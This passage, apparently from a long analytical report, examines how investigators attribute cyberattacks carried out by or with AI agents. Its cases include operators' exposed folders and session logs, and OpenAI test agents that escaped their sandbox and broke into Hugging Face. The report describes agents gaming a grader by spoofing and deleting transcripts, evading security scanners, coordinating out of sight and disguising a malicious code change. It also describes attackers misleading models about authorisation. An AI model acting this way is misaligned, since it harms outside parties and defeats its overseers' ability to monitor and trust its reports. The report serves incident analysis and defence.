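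Using several different models would be of limited help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so better models may not make more varied mistakes.

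*Names Can Hurt* (2026) has an example from programming, where models sometimes tell users to install software packages that don't exist. When one Llama model failed, the researchers passed the request to a larger Llama model, which also failed in 71 of 85 cases. The two often invented the same package names.

People on the same team don't make mistakes fully independently either. APT1's operators nearly all had the same keyboard setting, and ITG18 appears to have taught its methods by video. But people who share an office still differ in how careful they are, and a practitioner quoted earlier blamed most exposures on the "B team". An attacker who runs one model everywhere has no weaker group of operators, unless the model itself is weak, which would affect the whole operation.

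### What each cause predicts

The causes predict different patterns, so records from real operations could help to separate them.

| Cause | Would an agent share it? | What one would expect to observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fatigue | No | Agents' slips don't become more common late in the working day |
| Vanity | Probably not, though an agent may copy an operator's signature from old code | Few new signatures or boasts |
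| Private life | No, but an agent may use any account its operator leaves within reach | Links to the operator's other jobs and clients, not to hobbies or friends |
| Habit | Yes, from training | The same passwords, names and numbers in operations by unrelated attackers |
| Lost instructions | Yes | An agent follows a rule early in a session and breaks it after a summary |
| Ignored side effects | Yes | Open servers and leftover files in operations that otherwise succeeded |
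| Cost of new infrastructure | Yes, because the operator still pays for it | Reuse continues, but declines if replacement gets cheaper |
| Software defaults | Yes | The same revealing detail in every file until somebody changes the setting |
| Contact with outside services | Yes, and many agents also depend on a model provider | Other companies hold records of the operation even when the agent makes no mistake |
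| Little fear of arrest | The operator's attitude still matters | Groups that ignored earlier exposure give their agents few opsec instructions |

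## Traces left by AI agents that worked for human attackers

In 2026 an AI agent working for a Chinese-speaking hacker started a file server in the folder that held all the hacker's work. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, came across the server and read its contents. Unit 42 published its findings on 30 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*.

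### DeepSeek, Hermes Agent and the open home folder

The operator, who used the aliases knaithe and KnYuan, sent tasks through the messaging app Telegram to an AI agent. The agent combined DeepSeek, a model made by a Chinese company of the same name, with Hermes Agent, an open-source program that gave the model a command line. This let the model look for targets, download attack code and run it without anyone approving each step.

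One Telegram command led the agent to start a simple file server in the operator's home folder, where Linux users normally keep their files. Unit 42 found access keys for online services, attack scripts, target lists, a history of typed commands, settings for several AI tools and the agent's session logs.

Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, a city in southern China, citing activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the operator maintained a tool called 1DayNews. The tool collects announcements of serious software flaws from 17 sources, uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sends alerts over Telegram. Unit 42 doesn't explain what linked the server to the GitHub account, and it doesn't give the operator's real name.

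One session log from 7 May 2026 covers two failed break-in attempts. The agent began with Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow servers through FOFA, a Chinese search engine for machines on the internet. One server ran a vulnerable version, but the attack depended on a setting that the server's owner hadn't turned on. The agent wrote "exploitable probably 0" and looked for something better.

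The agent compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a tool for automating routine work, partly because the published attack code was popular on GitHub. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack also needed a web form that accepts files without a login, and the agent had not found one by the end of the recovered log.

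The operator had more success working by hand:

| Who attacked | Software | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Langflow | No break-in |
| Agent | n8n | No break-in |
| Operator | Citrix NetScaler, used for remote access to company networks | Stole data from three organisations |
| Operator | Marimo, a programming notebook | Ran commands on 11 machines |
| Operator | Apache Tomcat, a web server | Tried nine servers, with no confirmed success |
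| Operator | A Windows VPN component | Tried three machines, with no confirmed success |

The person and the agent can't be compared fairly, because they attacked different software and the agent's results come from a single session. The surviving records are also uneven. Unit 42 saw signs of bulk attacks on other machines but couldn't count them because the operator had deleted the list, while the agent's failures survived in detail, including its reasons for giving up.

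The operator was careful in other ways. They emptied folders of attack code after using it, and they connected to two American tools, Claude Code and Codex, through another company's proxy. They had also limited what Codex stored, and Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations. OpenAI keeps its own records whatever the user's settings, and it had already disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 calls the exposure of the operator's home folder unintentional, which is probably right given these precautions.

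### Whose mistake it was

Unit 42 concludes that the agent's autonomy directly caused the exposure and produced evidence that wouldn't have existed if the operator had worked by hand. The second claim is true of the session logs, but a person working by hand would also have had target lists, access keys and a command history in that folder. People also open such servers themselves, as ITG18 probably did.

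The answer depends mostly on the Telegram command, which Unit 42 doesn't quote. It could have been any of these:

- "Share my home folder." The operator made the mistake, and the agent did as instructed. A more cautious model might have warned the operator first.
- "Share the results folder." If the agent then shared the whole home folder, the mistake was the model's or the harness's.
- "Let me download the results." The operator left the choice of method and folder to the agent without mentioning that everything else was private. The model then chose a method that let in the whole internet, when it might have sent one file.

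The third possibility seems the most likely, because a careful operator probably wouldn't have named the home folder, and people often give agents a goal instead of exact steps. If so, the operator and the model are both at fault.

The harness may also be partly responsible for the exposure. The agent used Python's built-in file server, which can be started with a one-line command. The server shares the folder it starts in unless the command names another, and it requires no password. If Hermes Agent was running commands from the home folder, the model could have written an ordinary-looking command without accounting for where it would run. With the same model and message, a harness that started in an empty folder would have exposed almost nothing.

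A harness could also ask for approval before it opens a machine to the internet. But Unit 42 reports that the operator had removed the permission checks from all four of their AI tools, so the lack of a warning was at least partly the operator's choice.

To test how much the choice of model mattered, a researcher could give several models the same message in the same harness, many times each. If DeepSeek shared the home folder in 60% of runs and the other models did so in 5%, the model would be the main cause. If they all did so in 60% of runs, the message or the harness would be the more likely cause. Unit 42 doesn't report a test like this, and nobody can repeat the original conditions without the message.

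It is also unclear whether the agent had any instructions about secrecy. The operator's precautions were personal habits and settings in other programs, and an agent that didn't know about them would have had no particular reason to treat the home folder as sensitive. Unit 42 recovered the first task of the 7 May session but no later input from the operator, so the published record doesn't show whether the operator never gave such an instruction or gave one that the agent lost.

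### Other operations that researchers read from exposed files

Researchers have learned about several other AI-assisted operations in a similar way:

- Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations*, published in August 2026, describes a crime group that hacks web servers to steal data and manipulate search results. The security firm noticed a hacked machine contacting a download server, and found an open folder there.
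- OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who put Claude Code and Codex on a hacked server and ran attacks from it. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's working folder and passed it to the researchers. It held more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.
- VoidLink, the Linux malware that Check Point at first took for a team's work, became much easier to understand after its developer left a folder open.
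- AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) covers a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Attack plans and victims' data were on a public server without encryption.
- In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), Hunt.io and the security researcher Bob Diachenko describe three open folders on a server in Hong Kong, which they found in July. The 585 files included logs from Hermes Agent.

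None of these five reports attributes the exposure to an agent. In the OALABS case, the attacker chose to work on somebody else's machine, and in the other four, the researchers don't establish who made the files public. Unit 42's is the only one of the six cases in which researchers report that an agent opened the server, and one case is very little to generalise from.

The security firm CloudSEK found a very similar case. An operator was stealing from cryptocurrency companies with several agents, including Hermes Agent, and gave them tasks over Telegram. This operator's whole home folder was also public. Both operators used Hermes Agent and exposed their home folders, which is some reason to suspect the harness. The evidence is weak, though, because CloudSEK's operator was also running Claude Code, Codex and an agent called pi.

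Hunt.io searched its database of open folders for the place where Hermes Agent had stored its results on the Thai case's server. It got 575 hits, but each file counted as a hit, and that server alone had five. If five were typical, the 575 files would come from about 115 servers. Hermes Agent is also very popular, with over 140,000 "stars" from GitHub users by July 2026, and many of its users aren't attackers. The search shows that other people's results have been exposed, but not how often this happens or whether an agent exposed them.

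Some open folders may be part of how a group sets up its servers. The suspected Chinese operators who attacked government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan ran matching services on three servers, including an open folder on port 8888. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* reports 2,431 files in one of the folders. The repetition across servers looks more like a standard set-up than a one-off mistake by an agent. The agent Unit 42 described also used Python's file server on port 8888, but that choice is too common to link the two operations.

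Agents seem to have made these folders more informative. *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (The DFIR Report, 2026) describes an operator who used Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw. The exposed logs covered a search of millions of targets and more than 900 successful attacks.

### What agents and harnesses write down

AI tools produce a lot of text, much of which a human hacker probably wouldn't bother to write. UAT-10147 had an AI-written guide to attacking a certain kind of Microsoft web server. The guide's ninth section recorded a real intrusion, including the target's server names, network addresses and secret keys. A human hacker might keep such notes, but would have less reason to put them in a manual.

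For each successful break-in in the OALABS case, Claude drafted a report on how the attacker got in and how much money the stolen data might bring. One document, titled "Goldmine", ranked the victims by value. The attacker had told the models that the work was authorised security testing, which a list of likely ransom values makes hard to believe. The logs also recorded ten policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex, most of them when the attacker asked how to make money from the data.

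The FortiGate attacker's files include detailed accounts of failures. One ends with the assessment that a victim's most important systems were "well-protected". AWS could therefore see that the attacker usually gave up when the simplest methods didn't work. An investigator with only the victims' records would know much more about the successes than about the failures.

An agent's report that an attack worked may be wrong, so investigators also need the output of the commands, which a full session log normally includes. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs and other files that attackers left behind, describes an AI-assisted tool for stealing passwords and access keys. The tool's code mislabelled some software flaws and had features that didn't work as described.

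Some programs also save an operator's instructions automatically. VoidLink's developer used TRAE, a code editor with a built-in agent, which creates helper files containing key parts of the user's original guidance. The developer seems to have copied these files to the server along with the source code. Check Point Research didn't have the full conversation, but the helper files showed that the developer had first asked for a design and a plan, and had told the model not to write any code at that stage. The request also had a section on legal compliance, possibly to make the model more willing to help.

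Check Point then gave the recovered plans to a model in the same editor, and the model wrote code that resembled VoidLink. This fits Check Point's view that the developer built the malware from the plans. But a model might also write similar code from detailed documents written after the program was finished, so the early dates on the plans are better evidence.

One of UAT-10147's AI-written scripts included the full path to a file on the attacker's own computer, which exposed a username, much as debug paths do. The username, "dajiba", is a vulgar Chinese expression rather than a real name, but it could link the script to other files from the same machine.

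In the Thai case, a snapshot of Hermes Agent's settings contained the IP address the operator had used to connect to the server. The address belonged to a network in Hong Kong, and Hunt.io treats it as another machine in the operation. It may have been a relay, in which case it doesn't reveal the operator's location.

Instruction files can also reveal personal details. Many agents read a permanent file at the start of every session so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. Cisco Talos had no conversations to read in the case of the password-stealing tool, but the instruction file recorded that the user spoke French through voice input. The operator's notes were also in French, and Talos concluded with medium confidence that the operator was a French speaker.

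Prompts can also link an operator to his past activity. In another of Talos's cases, a man building a bulk email system told the model that he had once had about 50 million people on a site called Tubely, to persuade it that he was entitled to email them. Talos found complaints from 2009 to 2011 about Tubely collecting its users' address books, and matched the company behind the old site with the domain's registration record and the new operation.

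### A résumé in the session log

The attacker in the OALABS case revealed far more about himself. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his machines, he confirmed his home IP address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

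The attacker made an old human mistake by mixing his job search with his hacking, but the agent made it much easier to find. Somebody who edits a résumé in a word processor doesn't normally save it with the commands from a break-in, but can do so without noticing when using one agent for both. The FBI needed search warrants to connect Park Jin Hyok's day job with the Lazarus attacks, whereas OALABS found this attacker's job search and his hacking in the same set of logs.

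A session log can also lead to the wrong person. The attacker's copy of Claude Code came from a web developer's server that somebody had hacked on 2 February 2026. On 16 February somebody copied the entire server to a machine that the attacker controlled. The files still included months of the developer's own projects, so an investigator who accused the first person named in them might have accused a victim.

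OALABS Research separated the two users by sorting the sessions by date. A résumé from the later sessions wouldn't be enough on its own to identify the thief, since thieves have other people's documents and this one had several more stolen copies of Claude. The home IP address makes the identification more convincing, and the researchers say other evidence supported it.

An attacker who steals an agent may also gain access to its owner's account. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) lists what coding agents store on a user's computer, which for Codex and Claude Code can include login tokens and account identifiers. If the attacker used the owner's login, the provider's records would show the owner as the customer.

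### Keys and instructions inside malware

In all of these cases, the attacker's keys and instructions were on a machine the attacker was using. Malware that calls a model can deliver both to the victim, as SentinelLABS, the research team of the security firm SentinelOne, described in 2025.

Most malware arrives with its commands already written or gets them from a control server. A program can instead request commands from an AI model while running on the victim's computer. To use a provider's model, it needs instructions to send and an access key, which identifies the customer to the provider. If the developer stores both in the program, anyone who captures a copy may be able to extract them.

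When malware uses an AI model, the API key inside it may be more useful to an investigator than a control server's address, because the key leads to a customer account and whatever records the provider keeps about it. Two pieces of malware with the same key probably have a common source. The malware's instructions to the model are evidence of what the program was for, even if the model refused or the attack failed. They may also be weak evidence of the language the developer speaks.

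However, the account behind a key may belong to another victim. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign with stolen keys. If thieves sell the same key to several buyers, it could also make attackers who have never met look connected.

### Why there are so few state groups

Most of the operators in these cases were individuals or criminals. Unit 42 describes an opportunist who attacked whatever was vulnerable, while Cisco Talos and AWS think money was the motive in their cases. Check Point didn't tie VoidLink to a government.

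The two operations Hunt.io found look more like espionage, because government systems were among the main targets. But Hunt.io named no group in either case, and for the attack on the Thai finance ministry it had only low-to-medium confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese or knew it well. AI providers have reported clearer examples of state use. Anthropic's September report includes a state espionage operator, and the company uncovered the 2025 state campaign GTG-1002 from activity on its own service.

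The shortage of state groups doesn't show that they use agents more carefully. Suppose 1,000 criminals and 50 state teams use agents, and 2% of each leave a folder open. Researchers who found every open folder would expect 20 criminal cases and one state case. If state teams left folders open half as often, the expected number of state cases would be 0.5. Researchers who found one state case, or none, couldn't tell which rate was correct.

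State groups may leave fewer traces than less capable attackers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) observes that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces in open forums, though a forum post is a different kind of trace from an open server. State groups may also have rules about where staff can run an agent and what they can tell it. But ITG18 repeatedly left stolen data on public servers without using an agent, and it is hard to see why a group like that would become more careful after adopting one.

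State groups may also be harder to recognise from the files researchers do find. A large collection of well-made tools used to suggest a well-funded team, as VoidLink did at first. AWS notes that the FortiGate attacker's many custom tools would normally suggest one too. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation.

That leaves investigators more dependent on the choice of targets and on links to real people and organisations. In Unit 42's case, the agent attacked servers in China indiscriminately, which a Chinese state group would have little reason to do. The operator also spent several days attacking a Malaysian government body by hand, and used a proxy when they came back. That looks more like spying, but a freelancer hoping to sell the data might have done the same.

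## Break-ins by AI agents that no attacker directed

In all of those cases, a person had decided to attack somebody. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well two of its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The agents ran in sandboxes (sealed-off computers) and without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its customers. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some reached the internet through a server that OpenAI had set up to supply them with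 software packages.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI ran the agents, but it hadn't chosen the target and didn't know about the attack at the time.

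### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events and attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a harness for security research. It didn't know which model the agents ran on, or whether somebody had bypassed the safeguards on a provider's model or was running a downloaded one. It named no suspect and reported the attack to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, and OpenAI came forward the next day.

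A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July, in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The summary, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. (This is the figure behind the earlier slip-rate example, though hundreds of agents shared the work.)

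Much of this detail came from the agents' own logs. The agents had attacked from a server they had taken over outside both companies. Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from that server while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own records. The agents had encrypted many of the programs and commands they sent. Hugging Face first tried to read these with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then read most of the encrypted material with the help of GLM-5.2, a model it ran on its own computers.

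Hugging Face therefore knew far more about this intruder's methods than most victims learn about theirs. But another 17,000 commands of the same kind would not have identified the intruder without a second set of records to link them to.

Someone used to human attackers could also misread the records. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that its analysis had separated the real damage from "decoy activity". But the security firm HiddenLayer collected some of the agents' files from two public repositories and found much pointless repetition. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), its report, says that the agents wrote the same login procedure at least three times and guessed file names that a directory listing would have given them. Some of the apparent decoy activity may just have been several agents doing the same job.

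### How the companies matched their records

The two companies worked separately until 20 July:

| Date | OpenAI's side | Hugging Face's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a message board | |
| 9 July | Agents begin using a stranger's storage account | The earliest action in the later reconstruction |
| 10 July | An agent shares 14 exposed Hugging Face logins with the others | |
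| 11 July | | Agents read files on a production machine, then run commands |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at about 01:30 UTC | Agents gain control of several groups of servers |
| 13 July | Agents break into the package server again | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | | Public announcement, with no suspect |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected | |
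| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own test agents | |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Hugging Face confirms that it has seen the same traces |
| 21 July | Public disclosure | |

OpenAI's account starts on 8 July, when its agents got out, and dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on the outside server. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, but the sources differ on the date. OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

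The alert on 19 July was about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, and nothing connected it with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found that agents had been keeping files in an account at a storage company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to an ordinary user whose login details had leaked onto the internet. The files included credentials for Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them.

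Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigation showed that an attacker had taken them. It then told OpenAI that it had found the same storage account in its evidence, along with the hostname of OpenAI's package server (the server's name on the network).

None of these links is conclusive by itself. Credentials are long random strings, so two companies wouldn't come across the same ones by chance. But the agents had left stolen credentials in public repositories, and HiddenLayer points out that anyone watching those repositories could have copied them. OpenAI says only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident.

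The shared storage account is better evidence because it links the attack on Hugging Face to the attack on OpenAI's package server. However, its login details were also public, and it isn't fully independent of the credentials, since a stranger who got into the account would have found them there. The hostname helps most, because there is little reason for the name of one company's package server to appear in a break-in at another. OpenAI could then check the match against its agents' session logs, which few investigators of human hackers could do.

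### Comparison with the links people leave

Most of these links have a close counterpart in the human cases:

| Link | In the Hugging Face case | A human counterpart | Where the agents' link leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reused account | One storage account served attacks on both companies | The mailbox gfadel47, which received payment requests from about 100 accounts | A stranger whose login details had leaked |
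| Shared server | Agents ran much of the attack from one hijacked machine | The US web server that Lazarus hijacked and used against two entertainment companies | The innocent customer who rented the machine |
| Network name | OpenAI's hostname appeared in Hugging Face's evidence | The domain registration that led Kaspersky to an Uzbek military unit | OpenAI's network |
| Leftover material | Later agents found keys and code that earlier ones had stored | ITG18's training videos | The earlier agents |

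The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the agents got into four accounts on four services. They used one to relay their traffic and one to store data, and only read from the other two. The agents hadn't registered or paid for any of them, so the accounts had no customer records in OpenAI's name. An investigator who looked up the owners would have found four more victims, and the useful records would have been the addresses that the agents connected from.

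As late as 19 July, agents in another test, running on a different internal model, found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. They used these to make themselves administrators again. A defender who saw the same key in both attacks would naturally blame one intruder. Both attacks did come from the same organisation, but they were carried out by different agents, running on different models in separate tests.

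OpenAI had also tried to get rid of what earlier agents left behind. It took the compromised package server offline on 5 July, and the replacement had none of the old messages. Two days after large-scale testing resumed, the agents had a new message board with over a thousand messages. Some of these agents had been in training while an earlier board existed, and OpenAI thinks their training had rewarded them for improvising ways to communicate.

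HiddenLayer found that the agents consistently encrypted stolen secrets but left their status messages readable, a mix of care and carelessness much like that of the ITG18 operator who recorded himself. Most of the infrastructure names in HiddenLayer's report come from those messages. The firm retrieved 510 of the 544 files and other items it found in the two repositories, and they cover less than nine hours of the attack.

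Of the things that link human hackers to their break-ins, only private life has no counterpart here. The closest equivalent was evidence of the agents' assignment, which a human spy would rarely leave behind. HiddenLayer found a tool that searched Hugging Face's servers for the names of the test and the group that publishes its grading service.

### If OpenAI had stayed silent

Hugging Face had several leads of its own. Its evidence included the hostname, although OpenAI doesn't say in its report when Hugging Face found the hostname or how it got there. Hugging Face may also have had network addresses. Wijk and colleagues report that on 10 July it rejected some of the agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face kept a record of those requests, it had the same kind of evidence that hackers leave when they connect without their VPN. But OpenAI was also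 a customer, so its servers may well have connected for ordinary reasons too. A few rejected requests would have meant little until somebody suspected OpenAI, just as the scan of Sony's web server meant little at first.

The choice of targets would have narrowed the search further. The only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. That suggests somebody interested in these tests, such as an AI company, a university or a security firm. If 64 organisations fitted that description, Hugging Face would still have needed six bits of evidence to identify the right one, and the hostname could have provided them.

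The outside server was an application that a customer was running on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Its connection logs might also have shown where the agents' commands were coming from. Hugging Face could ask for those logs, and law enforcement could demand them, as the FBI did with records from Park Jin Hyok's email providers.

All of this would have led investigators to OpenAI's network, but a hacker who had broken into OpenAI and attacked from there would have left the same traces. The storage account might even have misled investigators, because it held tools for attacking OpenAI's own package server, which would have made OpenAI look like another victim.

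Hugging Face could therefore probably have worked out that the attack came through OpenAI, especially with help from law enforcement. It is much less likely that Hugging Face could have shown that the agents were OpenAI's own, because that would have required OpenAI's internal records or an employee willing to talk.

Outside researchers have since learned a lot from public traces, but this doesn't show that they could have named OpenAI. HiddenLayer published ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* followed on 25 September, so both groups already knew whose agents they were studying. HiddenLayer also acknowledges that its analysis can't independently prove where the files came from.

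OpenAI had to know that its agents were responsible before it could choose to stay silent, and it nearly didn't find out. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the package server to post messages. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. As late as 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about an attack that its own agents had carried out. Willison notes that OpenAI learned of their role only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. Without that request, OpenAI might have fixed its servers and never learned that its agents were behind the attack.

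### Agents with names, and nobody to charge

This case involves an organisation but no human hacker like UglyGorilla. OpenAI's records do identify individual agents, which gave themselves handles. One called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task it was working on. Wijk and colleagues could trace nearly every message they checked to the agent that wrote it.

The agents had trouble attributing messages to one another, because anybody could post to the message board under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered something. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. They sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

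Identifying the agent that carried out a break-in doesn't settle who is responsible. Schneier asks why the United States isn't charging OpenAI under its main computer crime law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from the lab. He also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If he is right, governments might have responded very differently to the same evidence if it had pointed to another country. Lin's hypothetical attack through a machine in Arkansas raised a similar problem. In this case, investigators know which company's agents carried out the attack but still have to decide how to classify it.

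### Hiding from the scorer

The agents often hid what they were doing, mostly to fool the test. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August, after six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they wrote in their reasoning that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Such statements may not reflect what they believed. The agents spent days trying to deceive this scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag.

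Agents that had seen a calculated flag described themselves as "poisoned", because their transcripts recorded it. They aimed to remove the evidence or to stage a convincing break-in that would explain how they got the flag. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. One agent, which assigned work to many of the others, devoted more than 15% of its assignments to the problem.

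They partly succeeded. Agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran a different one, and shared the method on the board. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST" instead. All the alterations the researchers found were small trials like this. The agents couldn't change what a transcript already contained. Some deleted local logs, but this had no effect on the real record.

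OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the graders and monitors use some other record. Anyone using session logs as evidence needs to check a log the agent can alter against one it can't. In this case, altering OpenAI's transcripts would not have changed Hugging Face's own logs.

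The agents were much less careful in their written reasoning, where they discussed these plans openly. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?", but the reasoning was logged and the investigators read it.

### Hiding from the victim

Agents also often worked around automated security checks at both companies, usually because a check had blocked their next step. For example, when a scanner rejected an upload that contained a stolen credential, an agent planned to disguise the credential. This kind of evasion can prevent an alarm, but the agents seem to have been trying mainly to get the upload through.

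Attempts to mislead people were rare in the transcripts. In the clearest example, an agent used stolen access to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. Another chose to request a dataset from a stolen account that looked well established, because the dataset's owner would be more likely to approve the request. Human intruders use the same tricks. Swarm traces also reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work. This is compatible with Wijk and colleagues' findings, because a handful of such attempts could easily occur among thousands of actions.

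Neither kind of hiding did much to protect OpenAI. The agents had instructions to solve a task in a particular way, and Wijk and colleagues describe no attempt to conceal which company was running them. The effort to fool the scorer produced more evidence, because the agents wrote thousands of messages about it and stored their tools where others could find them.

This is little evidence of how well an agent would hide a state hacking group that had told it to. That agent would have an instruction to follow, which it might forget, whereas these agents had none. They did show that agents can tamper with a log when they have a reason to, so an operator who wanted logs altered would have some chance of getting an agent to do it.

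### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues unusually good access, including to the agents' full reasoning. It also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

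Wijk and colleagues studied a period that ended on 13 July, so they didn't examine the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The messages they did examine may have been altered or incomplete, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to change or delete old messages. Wijk and colleagues think such tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out. They also estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

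The amount of text was a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to go through them. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and its first account of the mislabelled code change didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

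These problems matter more for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, which depends heavily on what GPT-5.6 Sol detected and how it classified it. Running the same model over the transcripts again would be a poor check, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. The other main finding about concealment, that agents tried to fool the scorer, is well documented, since people can read the messages and look at the altered results. The count of 96 altered transcripts is a minimum, because the search missed at least one known case and a successful alteration might leave nothing to find.

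The investigators also disagree with both companies about the motive, although all three had the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI and Hugging Face say that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled about 60% as trying to learn how the scorer worked and about 30% as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The two motives often overlap, and the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail.

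### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which its Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

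Although the models hid nothing, Anthropic discovered the incidents only when it later searched its stored records. Investigators usually start with a known attack and look for the attacker, as Hugging Face did. Anthropic already knew whose agents it was examining and had to find out whether they had attacked anyone.

Its first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed one of the four incidents. The search more likely left out the relevant record than failed to detect the break-in in it, since a later search covered about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many records.

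Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, so somebody who read the transcripts of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have only a 2% chance of seeing one. An automated search can cover every transcript, but if it wrongly flagged one in 100,000, a search of 481 million would produce about 4,800 false alarms for somebody to check.

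## Reasoning traces and provider logs as evidence

OpenAI could check Hugging Face's evidence against its own agents' logs because it was both the operator and the provider. In most intrusions, the operator and provider are different parties with different records. Which records investigators can read also depends on whether the attacker uses a provider or privately runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download).

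| Record | Who can read it if a provider hosts the model | Who can read it if the attacker runs the model alone |
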